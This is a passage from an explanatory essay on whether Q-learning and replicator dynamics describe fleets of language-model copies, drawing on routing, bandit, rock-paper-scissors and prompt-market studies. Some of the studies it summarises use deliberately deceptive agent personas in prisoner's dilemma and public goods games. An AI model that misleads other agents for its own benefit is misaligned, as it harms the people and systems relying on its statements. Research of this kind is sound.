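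To get out of such a position, a copy has to accept more conflicts for a while. Wang offered each copy a tool that picked a role at random, using weights the copy chose. In tests on single copies, Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool to leave the position in 21 of 96 trials. GPT-6.2 Astra never did in 496 trials, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost never did. In a simple simulation based on these measurements, Opus had a 94% chance of removing every conflict within 40 rounds, and the other models had at most an 8% chance.

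The full runs agreed. Opus removed all conflicts after 22 rounds from one starting arrangement and after 34 from another. The other models still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds from the first arrangement. With so few runs, the experiment can confirm the models' ranking but not the exact probabilities.

Some outcomes cannot be predicted, even in principle, from one copy's rule alone. In a second experiment, twelve copies moved in opposite directions along three lanes. In five of eight runs they sorted themselves into one-way lanes, but the direction of each lane differed between runs. Nothing in the rule favours one arrangement over another, so the result depends on the starting positions and chance.

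Wang also found that the models' answers varied very little when one option was clearly best. When told to behave like a particle that picks one of two states with given probabilities, all four models returned the more likely state. In a congestion game, a rule like this would correspond to a very large k. If copies reacted this way to the previous round's delays, nearly the whole fleet would move from one service to the other and back.

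### When the wording changes the outcome

Measurements on single copies were less successful in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). The researchers placed 17 copies on a circle. At each step, a copy read where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, move back or stay. The copies had no memory and no instruction to gather in one place.

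The researchers changed only how the text described the positions. One version gave six summary numbers, and two others listed the fraction of copies in each of 24 sectors. GPT-5.4-mini copies gathered in all 12 runs with the summary numbers and in none with the lists. Claude Haiku 4.5 copies did the reverse when each move covered a larger distance, gathering in all six runs with either list and in none with the summary.

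Ezaki and colleagues then measured how single copies responded to artificial arrangements of the others. A tendency to move towards a nearby group was not enough to make copies gather. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this tendency with the summary numbers too, but its copies did not gather there. The artificial arrangements contained one tight group, whereas those in a running population kept changing and often contained several.

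The researchers also trained statistical models to imitate the copies' choices. All the models predicted responses to new artificial arrangements well. For the two list formats, however, the training data did not cover the arrangements that occurred in running populations, so the researchers did not test those models further. The model for the summary numbers at first predicted that copies would stay where they were in situations where they moved. After a revision, it predicted 44 new runs better on average, though not in every respect. A measured rule is therefore reliable only for the kinds of situations that the measurements covered.

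The rule also depends on the whole prompt. Adding irrelevant text to the same six numbers changed GPT's choice probabilities by an average of 0.41, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The average difference between the original three descriptions was smaller, at 0.34. Ezaki and colleagues tested the irrelevant text only on single copies. If such effects carry over to a fleet choosing between search services, an update that only reformats the delay report could change the slope of F, and so start or stop a swing, even though the weights and the services stay the same.

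## The view that copies learn within their context

A rule that never changes can still produce learning if its input includes a record of past results. A Q-learner is an example. Its program stays the same while it runs, and only its stored numbers change. If it has received the rewards r_1 to r_n from service A, its Q-value for A is

Q_A = (1 − α)^n × (starting value) + α[r_n + (1 − α)r_{n−1} + (1 − α)²r_{n−2} + …]

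Anyone with the full list of a Q-learner's past choices and rewards could work out its Q-values and next choice probabilities. A frozen copy with such a list in its context could have a reaction rule that gives the same probabilities. A fleet of these copies would behave just like a population of Q-learners, so the Q-learning dynamics would describe both equally well.

This argument shows only that a frozen model could act as a Q-learner, but there is some evidence that real models do something similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, while the open model Llama 3 70B worked on trial-and-error tasks, some of its internal signals resembled Q-values and others resembled prediction errors, the gaps between expected and actual results. Changing these signals altered the model's behaviour in predictable ways, which suggests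 that the model was using them.

### The parts of a Q-learner

A Q-value would correspond to a copy's estimate of how good an action is, which the copy recomputes from its context each time it acts instead of storing it. The learning rate, α, corresponds to how far one more result in the record shifts the estimate. Forgetting corresponds to how quickly a result loses influence as newer ones follow it. These two quantities could be unrelated in a copy, whereas α determines both in a Q-learner.

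The exploration temperature T corresponds to how weakly the copy's choice depends on the difference between its estimates. It is different from the sampling temperature in the model's software. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tried sampling temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2 and found very little effect on two models' choices.

Researchers can estimate these quantities by fitting a Q-learner to a model's choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) does this for bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. The fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 when neither option was better, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one was. With α = 0.09, a reward loses half of its influence after about seven more rewards from the same option, and with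 α = 0.22 after about three. In the tasks with equal options, the fitted temperature was about 0.2, the lowest value the method allowed, so the true values may be lower. An agent like this changes its estimates slowly but acts on even small differences between them.

Temperature has the same units as reward, so a value from a bandit task need not apply to search delays. If the value did apply, and every copy read both delays after each round, then at T = 0.2 the fleet would settle for learning rates up to about 0.19 and oscillate at higher ones. The fitted learning rates lie on both sides of this threshold. Even if copies are Q-learners, the existing estimates are too rough to predict whether a fleet would be stable.

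Some studies also add terms that the Q-learning dynamics lack. The choice formulas in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) include a bonus for options the player is uncertain about and another for repeating the previous choice.

### Rock-paper-scissors against bots

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, searched for the learning rule instead of assuming one. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots, or 90,000 moves. Before every move, it read the rules, the complete record of the game and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. It had no other memory, so any improvement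 during a game had to come from the record.

Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to beat the next one. Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people had in an earlier experiment with the same bots, and found the bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the history grew, perhaps because it could not use a long history well.

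The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model write short programs and repeatedly revise them. Each program had to predict a player's next move from the earlier moves and rewards, using at most ten adjustable parameters. Programs scored higher for accuracy and simplicity. For each model, Wang and colleagues examined the simplest program that predicted new games almost as well as the best one.

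All four programs contained a form of Q-learning. Three of them kept 27 Q-values, one for each possible move after each of the nine combinations of moves in the previous round. The program for GPT OSS 120B kept only three. Each program moved its Q-values toward the rewards and let old values decay. Each also updated the values of moves the model had not made, since their rewards could be worked out from the opponent's move. The program for human players did not. If copies in a fleet also learned about moves they had not made, they would avoid one of the problems that made the equation fail for ordinary Q-learners, which learn only about the actions they take.

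The programs also contained a model of the opponent, which they used to predict its next move. For GPT OSS 120B, this recorded only how often the opponent played each move. The Gemini programs recorded which move tended to follow each of the opponent's moves, and the GPT 5.1 program used the opponent's previous two moves. The programs favoured the best reply to the predicted move as well as moves with high Q-values.

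As a baseline, Wang and colleagues extended experience-weighted attraction, a standard model of human learning that combines learning from rewards with learning about opponents. Their version kept separate values for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. The discovered programs predicted every model's moves significantly better than this baseline. They also did at least as well as a neural network trained for the same task.

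The predictions still left much unexplained. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, compared with 0.333 for random guessing. Some of the unexplained variation may be real randomness in the model's play.

Q-learning appeared in nearly all of the programs that offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity, though the researchers checked this only for human players and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They present the programs as hypotheses about behaviour, not accounts of what happens inside a model. The search may also have favoured Q-learning, because the prompt told the language model writing the programs that it was an expert in fields including multi-agent reinforcement learning. The language model would try familiar ideas first, and an unfamiliar rule might fit just as well.

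More importantly for a fleet, the opponents were bots, not copies. A bot with a fixed rule keeps playing the same pattern no matter how well the player learns it.

### Recency and habit

Other experiments found simpler behaviour. Horowitz and Plonsky tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four tasks in which they chose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the models saw the payoffs of both options, so they could learn without exploring. In one task, option A always gave 0, while option B gave 1 in 90% of rounds and −10 in the rest. B loses 0.1 per round on average, but the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time. They avoided B immediately after a loss of 10, but this effect had almost disappeared one round later.

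The researchers compared all choices with a recency rule of picking whichever option paid more in the last round. Averaged over the four tasks, the models' choices matched this rule 78% to 91% of the time, and human players' choices matched it 67% of the time. The models' agreement was still 82% to 84% when the prompt repeated the full history before each choice, although they could then have calculated which option had paid more on average.

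In Q-learning terms, the recency rule has a learning rate of 1 and a very low temperature. If a fleet followed it in 78% of choices, the share using service A would keep swinging between 22% and 78%. Learning was much slower in the bandit tasks. The studies used different tasks and feedback, so the effective learning rate may depend on the situation as well as the model.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found a similar habit in rock-paper-scissors with six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In half of the games between models, a model's next move depended detectably on the last outcome. After a loss, these models usually switched to the move that their previous move would have beaten, often more than 60% of the time. For example, a model that lost with rock would usually play scissors next. This follows the recency rule, since scissors beats the paper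 its opponent had just played. Recency doesn't always explain the habit, however, because two Claude models often made the same kind of switch after a win.

Whether this habit works depends on the opponent. One bot usually repeated a winning move, so after winning with paper it tended to play paper again and lose to scissors. Over 50 rounds, the models won 4.5 more rounds than this bot on average. Another bot usually switched from paper to rock after winning with paper, and rock beats scissors. The models hardly adjusted, and won 6.4 fewer rounds than this bot. Human players beat both bots. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested were much better at exploiting bots, so this rigidity may be less common now.

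Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained a simple statistical model to recover an estimate of this probability from each model's internal activity. The recovered estimates were usually more accurate than the estimates the models gave when prompted, but the models made poor use of them. In about 95% of games, always choosing the best reply to the recovered estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

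This is a problem for the comparison with Q-learning. A Q-learner's choice probabilities follow directly from its Q-values, but these models seemed to contain useful information that only weakly affected their choices.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that, after 15 rounds, the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. A Q-learner instead gives older rewards less weight. With α = 0.1, the first of 15 rewards from an action accounts for only about 2% of the estimate. In a related test, the models had to infer which of two types of opponent they faced. They responded to new evidence by roughly the right amount at first but too weakly in later rounds, so a single learning rate cannot describe both stages.

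### The form of the history

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) comes closest to testing a fleet. In its experiments, 18 identical GPT-4o agents chose routes for 40 rounds in a game much like the one with two search services. In the first version, each of two routes cost 210 plus 10 for every agent on it. At equilibrium, nine agents take each route, and each agent's cost is 300.

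The researchers varied three features of the history they gave the agents, producing eight forms. The history was either the full conversation, including the agent's earlier answers, or a summary of each round's results. It showed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and either the agent's payoffs or its regrets (how much more it would have earned on the best route).

With the full conversation, only about 15% of agents were on the less crowded route in a typical round. At that split, the less crowded route costs 237 and the other costs 363. With summaries, about 40% were on the less crowded route, and the agents moved closer to equilibrium over time, whereas those with the full conversation made little or no progress. This difference does not show in the long-run averages. With the full conversation, each route averaged about nine agents because the crowd kept switching routes.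 With summaries of an agent's own choices and regrets, play was more stable, but the average split was 7.9 to 10.1.

The second version added a third route that was always at least as good as the other two, so all 18 agents use it at equilibrium. The table shows the average number of agents that actually used it.

| What the history reports | Full conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, own payoffs | 4.7 | 10.9 |
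| Own choices and payoffs | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, own regrets | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices and regrets | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 14.8, and simulated agents using multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule, averaged 13.9. The copies were either much further from equilibrium than the simulated agents or closer to it, depending on the form of their history.

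Goodyear and colleagues suggest, from reading the agents' explanations, that agents with the full conversation often considered only the last round. Agents that saw everyone's choices sometimes predicted correctly that others would crowd a route and then chose it anyway. These observations are informal, and the experiment used a single model, which is now old.

A Q-learner would make the same choices whether its past rewards came in a table or a conversation, so no single learning rate and temperature for GPT-4o could explain all eight results. Anyone applying the Q-learning dynamics to a fleet would have to re-estimate these values whenever developers changed how they presented the history.

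### Cutting, summarising and clearing the context

A Q-learner's memory fades gradually, but a copy loses everything that drops out of its context. This can happen when developers remove the oldest entries, replace them with a summary, or start again with an empty context.

Removing old results from a copy's context can give the remaining ones more weight. Suppose a copy weights past results like a Q-learner with α = 0.1. The last 20 results carry 88% of the total weight, so losing everything older makes little difference. The last five carry only 41%, so if the context contains only these five and the copy divides its full weight among them, the latest result's weight rises from 10% to 24%. The copy then reacts like a faster learner, and the fleet is more likely to overshoot. Goodyear and colleagues did not test this, because every form of history they used covered all earlier rounds.

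A summary can help, as in the routing game, but it can also omit information a copy needs. If the summary shows only that route A has been faster on average, a copy cannot tell whether the fleet has been switching back and forth between routes.

No one seems to have tested the effect of clearing the contexts of copies that play one another, but we can estimate it for copies that learn like Q-learners. In the earlier example, the two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, with α = 0.1 and T = 0.5. We assume that copies with empty contexts choose either action with equal probability, and that copies update both values each round. Copies that keep their contexts end up taking the better action 88% of the time. If the software clears each context with a probability of 5% per round, so that a context lasts 20 rounds on average, this falls to 77%. If contexts last five rounds on average, it falls to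 63%.

More generally, let μ be the probability that a context is cleared in a given round, and c_i the probability that a copy with an empty context takes action i. Clearing then changes the share x_i by

μ(c_i − x_i)

per round on average. This has the same form as the pull toward a fixed mixture in the replicator-mutator equation of Bauer and colleagues. It can steady a fleet by limiting how far the copies move together. However, it also produces copies with records of different lengths and therefore different policies, which an equation for the overall share ignores.

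The default probabilities c_i need not be equal. Horowitz and Plonsky noticed that their models, especially GPT-4o mini, tended to choose the option listed first in the prompt. If every new context listed service A first, frequent clearing could keep pushing copies toward A, even when A was slow. Clearing every context at once would return the fleet to its default share in one round.

Stored notes could carry experience from one context to the next. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, tested four agent designs that use such notes in repeated games, including Four in a Row and a small version of Othello. The agents sometimes improved, but the gains were noisy and often disappeared. Most human players improved on most measures, usually within ten games. The agents' notes contained sensible advice, such as checking for threats, but the agents did not apply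 it consistently.

### When copies face copies

Modelling an opponent works differently when the opponents are copies of oneself, because every copy that reacts to a pattern helps to change it. Take the earlier fleet with k = 6, which keeps swinging because its copies avoid whichever service was crowded in the last round. A copy that kept track of what follows what, as the Gemini programs do, would notice that a crowded round on A comes before an empty one. It would then expect the next round to resemble the one before last. If all copies acted on this forecast after two rounds with 60% and 35% on A, the percentages on A would be

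60, 35, 35, 71, 71, 23, 23, 84, 84, 12

The swing now takes four rounds instead of two, and the forecast is wrong almost every time. The copies would then have to revise their forecasts, which would change the pattern again. The replicator equation cannot represent this because it makes a share's growth depend only on current payoffs.

The replicator equation may also fail to describe Q-learning when players' choices depend on past moves. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the match between the two to stateless games, in which agents do not adjust their choices to a changing situation. A mixed strategy for rock-paper-scissors takes two numbers to describe, since the third probability follows from the others. Describing a player with a separate mixed strategy for each of the nine possible previous rounds takes 18. Two populations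 of such players could have the same share of each move and still develop differently.

The replicator equation also requires small steps. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) lists little experimentation as one of the simplifications that lead from Q-learning to the plain replicator equation, and copies that choose almost deterministically meet that condition. But the low temperature that makes their choices almost deterministic also makes each step larger, and short memory makes the steps larger still. Adding more copies would not make the steps smaller.

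No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted the replicator equation or the Q-learning dynamics to copies of one model playing one another. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) and *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) both apply the replicator equation to language models, but to calculate which types of agent would spread, not how a copy learns. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each model also played against itself, but they do not report those games separately. Goodyear and colleagues studied identical copies and compared their results with those of simulated learning rules, but did not fit a rule to the copies' choices.

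## The view that selection among models and prompts follows replicator dynamics

The replicator equation does not require individuals to learn, since it began as a model of animals that keep the behaviour they were born with. A copy with frozen parameters and a fixed prompt resembles such an animal. If users tend to move to models and prompts that work better, the equation could describe the shares of different types, where a type is a combination of model and prompt. This view assumes frozen parameters, which are a problem for the comparison with Q-learning.

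*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection alone can change how a population of copies behaves. The 20 agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for submitting an answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (fragment of text) an agent wrote cost one unit. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory, feedback or information about how the market paid them.

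Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second. The second market selected for short answers, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes, so it also selected for wrong answers without rewarding them. In a control without payments, where the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rewording itself may therefore favour careful prompts, but both markets ended up significantly different from the control.

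This is good evidence that selection can act on frozen copies, but each agent's earnings depended on its own answers, not on the other agents or how common its prompt was. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two types' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. The shares can cycle only if payoffs depend on the mixture of types, because constant payoffs can move the ratio in only one direction.

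### Measuring payoffs between types

Researchers can measure how payoffs depend on the mixture by letting the types play one another. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* shows how this works for one model, Gemma 3 12B, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

1. Choose the types. The study used three hidden personas. The neutral one only maximises its payoff, the benevolent one avoids deceiving or exploiting others, and the deceptive one misleads them for its own benefit.
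2. Play every type against every type, including itself. Each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds with messages between the players and 15 without. Each intended move had a 10% chance of being reversed.
3. Average the results in a payoff matrix.
4. Put the matrix into the replicator equation and find out where the shares go.

The study gives this matrix of average payoffs per round:

| Payoff to | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
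|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

In a population with equal shares of the three personas, benevolent agents would average 1.97, neutral agents 1.91 and deceptive agents 1.59, so the deceptive share would shrink. Because benevolent agents get the highest payoff against every opponent, they would eventually take over any population that includes them.

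However, the benevolent persona's advantage against neutral opponents is only 0.01, which could easily be luck in so few games. The researchers resampled their games 2,000 times and repeated the analysis for each sample. When agents could exchange messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of samples, meaning that small numbers of the other types would die out. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of samples and an all-deceptive one in 26%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because some samples have more than one stable outcome, and which one the population reaches depends on the starting shares.

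The game also matters. In a four-player public goods game with messages, a single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38. A type that earns more within its group may still not spread, as Huynh and colleagues showed when they found different winners in small and large populations.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* applied the same method to Kimi K2 agents that read their opponents' earlier programs and then submitted their own to play the game. One type of agent simply maximised its payoff, another did so without deception, and a third used deception where it helped. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can take coins meant for their opponent, the simple maximisers took over the population from every starting mixture. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up either all cooperative or all deceptive.

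### A cycle among three prompts

Neither study found a cycle, but the popularity of different prompts could in principle cycle, as it can for the moves in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose companies use agents to trade with one another, and each company chooses one of three prompts. A trusting agent accepts what its partner says, a cheating agent lies about its goods, and a checking agent pays to verify everything. The numbers below are invented.

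| Payoff to | Against trusting | Against cheating | Against checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cheating | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If 60% of agents are trusting and 20% each are cheating and checking, a trusting agent's average payoff is 2.8, a cheating one's is 3.2 and a checking one's is 2.4. The population average is 2.8. Cheating therefore grows at 40% per unit of time, checking shrinks at the same rate, and trusting initially holds steady. As cheating spreads, checking becomes worthwhile and starts to grow. Once most agents check, few can be cheated, and trusting agents do best because they avoid the payoff lost to checking.

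Each prompt's share cycles between 13% and 60% about every 12 units of time, although no copy changes its behaviour.

A small change to the matrix would end the regular cycle. If the payoff for cheating a trusting agent were 4.5 instead of 4, the shares would spiral in to a steady mixture. If it were 3.5, they would spiral outward, and each prompt in turn would come closer to taking over. Regular cycles among three types require an exact balance between gains and losses, which a matrix estimated from a few games would almost never have. A study should therefore look for spirals rather than regular cycles.

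The shares can spiral or cycle only around a rest point at which all three types coexist. In the persona study, such a point appeared as a saddle, which paths approach and then leave, in 4.6% of the samples without messages and 0.05% of those with messages. This is fairly good evidence against cycles among those three personas, but it does not rule out cycles among other types. Three types could not have produced chaos, because three shares that add up to 100% can vary in only two dimensions.

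Some systems are designed to prevent cyclic adaptation. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses a language model to evolve programs that fight each other in a simulated computer. Each new program has to compete with all the previous champions, which avoids cycles. Users choosing a prompt don't follow such a rule, because they only need one that does well against the prompts in use now.

### From imitation to the replicator equation

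Users do not have offspring, so the equation needs another mechanism. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use payoff-biased imitation, as Huynh and colleagues did. In each round, every user compares results with one other user chosen at random. A user of type j who meets a user of type i adopts type i with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_i − π_j)))

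Here π_i and π_j are the two payoffs, and β is the strength of selection. With β = 0, users ignore payoffs and copy half the time. With a very large β, they copy whenever the other user did better.

The replicator equation follows if the population is large and β is small. A fraction x_j of users have type j, and each of them meets a user of type i with probability x_i. The flow from j to i is therefore x_i x_j times the probability above, and the flow from i to j is x_i x_j times one minus that probability. Subtracting one from the other gives a net flow to i of

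x_i x_j tanh(β(π_i − π_j)/2)

For small values of z, tanh(z) is approximately z. Adding up the flows from all other types then gives

change in x_i per round = (β/2) x_i (π_i − π̄)

where π̄ is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation multiplied by β/2. The approximation is good even for moderate differences: with β = 1 and a payoff difference of 0.4, tanh gives 0.197 instead of 0.2.

The factor β/2 allows an estimate of how long a cycle would take. In the invented trading example with β = 1, a cycle of 12 units of time takes about 24 rounds of comparison, which is about half a year if users compare weekly and two years if they compare monthly.

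The derivation also shows that users need to see another user's payoff and be able to copy the type that produced it, but they do not need to understand the game or know how many others use each type.

### When the population is small

In a finite population, chance as well as selection changes how many users have each type. Suppose 512 users are split evenly between two types, and one type's payoff is higher by 0.01. With β = 1, selection moves an average of about 0.6 users per round to the better type, while random copying moves about ten users in one direction or the other. It takes more than 200 rounds for the cumulative effect of selection to exceed that of random copying.

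Multiplying all payoffs by ten changes how fast population shares move under the replicator equation, but not the path they follow. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that scale matters in simulations of evolution that include chance, because selection at very small stakes is so weak that the shares change mostly at random.

If no new types arrive, chance eventually leaves only one. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated populations of 12 agents in which copies of successful agents replace others. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with strategies that language models had written under an aggressive, cooperative or neutral prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a standard prompt and four agents of each attitude at the start, 49% of 500 runs ended all cooperative, 49% all neutral and 2% all aggressive. The cooperative and neutral strategies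 behaved almost identically, so the replicator equation would let them coexist for a very long time, but in this small population at least one of them always disappeared.

The three trading prompts would not keep cycling in a population of 12 either. Eventually, one prompt would vanish by chance when its share was low. The prompt that beats it would then lose its main advantage, and one of the two survivors would take over. Cycles could continue only if users sometimes tried prompts that nobody else was using.

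### Hundreds of simulated users

Willis and colleagues ran the largest simulation of this kind. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, and then to turn each strategy into a program. This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. The programs are fixed but can respond to what happened earlier in a game.

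The simulation ran for 2,000 generations with 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, users played four games in random groups, compared payoffs and sometimes copied another user's model and attitude. Each user also had a small chance of switching to a random model or attitude, which kept any type from disappearing for good.

There were three games. In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and split equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource that recovers only if enough of them limit their harvest. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total payoff and 100% for the best.

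| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish prompts dominated in large groups, with bad results for everyone. GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish prompt had 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. The researchers suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some happen to contain only collective users, who do well together. Small groups may also help for the simpler reason that players get back more of what they contribute. In the public goods game, a player gets back half of its own contribution in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64.

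Zúñiga Bolívar found a more hopeful result. When the three attitudes started with equal numbers and moves were never reversed by mistake, cooperation was the most common outcome for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt style. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the different selection process or the different population size explains the contrast with Willis and colleagues. Group size may matter more than either, because a strategy can punish a defecting partner in a two-player game but can only punish everyone at once in an anonymous group of 64. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, which evolved prompts among 50 GPT-4o agents, found that cooperation lasted but its stability depended heavily on who was connected to whom.

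Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" and write that it describes "the attractor landscape of the dynamics, not the timescale". It identifies where the population tends to end up, but not when a real one would get there. It also cannot show whether the shares cycle. They report that each population fluctuates around an attractor, but averaging over 100 generations and 100 runs would hide regular cycles as well as random fluctuations.

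### How usage shares move

Users do switch models, some of them quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can change models by editing one line. A typical frontier version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and three quarters within 20 weeks. After a year, about 4% of its original share remained. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Most of the loss came from applications changing models rather than from some applications replacing others.

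The logarithm of a frontier version's share fell by about 0.07 per week. The replicator equation would give the same decline for a type whose payoff stayed 0.07 below the average, but Zhang and colleagues explain the decline without imitation. In their model, buyers choose among the available versions by capability and price, and a version loses share at a rate equal to its rivals' rate of improvement multiplied by how much buyers care about capability.

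If companies stopped releasing models, the replicator equation predicts that the better versions would keep gaining share until one took over, while the buyers' choice model predicts that shares would stay where they were, because buyers would have the same options. New versions arrive too often for anyone to observe which prediction is right.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and an investment firm, looked at models with publicly available weights on the same marketplace. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of the text that these models processed. A year later, no single model had more than 25%, and several newcomers had reached large-scale use within weeks. Selection with constant payoffs would instead increase concentration over time. Possible reasons for the difference are that new models keep arriving and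 that different uses favour different models. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share halved in nine weeks for programming but in seven months for role-play, and did not fall at all for translation.

### What users know when they switch

The imitation model assumes that users see one another's payoffs, but no study seems to have measured how often they do. A user whose searches are slow can see the delay but may not know whether the model, the prompt or a crowded service caused it. Another user's better result could also be due to luck.

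Many users do not compare models themselves. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month of its data, and that the typical application sent all its text to one model. Developers can still learn from published test scores or from colleagues, but these show how capable a model is in general, not how well it does against the current mix of other agents.

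Some users switch models without deciding to. Zhang and colleagues note that companies usually change the default model in their consumer products when they release a new one, which moves many people at once whether or not the new model suits them better. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), developers on OpenRouter can also name fallback models that take over under specified conditions. Large businesses switch more slowly because they have to test a new model with their existing systems, while OpenRouter's figures mostly describe buyers who can switch easily.

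Habit also slows switching. Aubakirova and colleagues found groups of early users who stayed with a model far longer than later users did. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute almost none of a version's lost share to price competition, although buyers did consider price when choosing between versions. Companies rarely changed a version's price after its release.

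The most serious problem for the equation is that the set of types keeps changing. A cycle among the trading prompts would take about 24 weeks with weekly comparisons, and by then a typical frontier version has lost more than three quarters of its share to newer ones. With monthly comparisons, the cycle would take two years, but companies typically stop serving a version after 16 months.

Prompts can stay in use after a model is replaced, so a cycle among prompts might continue from one version to the next. The payoffs would have to stay similar, and the evidence on this is mixed. When eight of the twelve agents in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations started out aggressive, aggression took over in 22% of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini and a standard prompt, compared with 66% for its predecessor ChatGPT-4o in an earlier study. When each attitude started with the same number of agents, the results for Claude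 Sonnet 4.6 were almost the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Slow selection and fast choices

Selection cannot change a fleet in which every copy runs the same model with the same prompt. Because there is only one type, its payoff equals the average payoff, and the replicator equation gives no change in its 100% share. The fleet can still swing between search services, and retraining can change every copy at once, but neither involves competition between types.

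In a mixed fleet, the equation would describe the share of each type, and the types' reaction rules would still determine the share of copies on each service. These shares can change at very different speeds, since copies might choose a service every minute while users might reconsider their prompts every month.

The earlier fleet with k = 6, which swings between about 7% and 93% on service A, shows how the two could interact. With the same delays as before, the crowded service takes about 4.7 seconds and the other about 1.3, so the fleet's copies wait 4.5 seconds on average. A copy prompted to choose either service with equal probability would wait only 3 seconds on average.

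Users who compared their waiting times would therefore tend to adopt the random prompt, and the swing would shrink as they did. With 20% of copies choosing at random, the share on A would alternate between 24% and 76%. With slightly more than a third choosing at random, the swing would die out, as in the earlier example of a mixed fleet. Both prompts would then give an average wait of 3 seconds, so users would no longer have a reason to switch. This calculation assumes that users can see each other's delays and know which prompt caused them, and nobody seems to have tested it with real models. If it is right, selection would make the fleet only barely stable, and a few users switching back by chance could restart a small swing.

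## Deployed models whose weights are updated from use

The fleets discussed so far kept their weights fixed while people used them. Developers retrain their models, but usually long after releasing a version. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has shortened that delay to hours for two of its models, using programmers' reactions to each version to train the next.

### From a reaction to a reward

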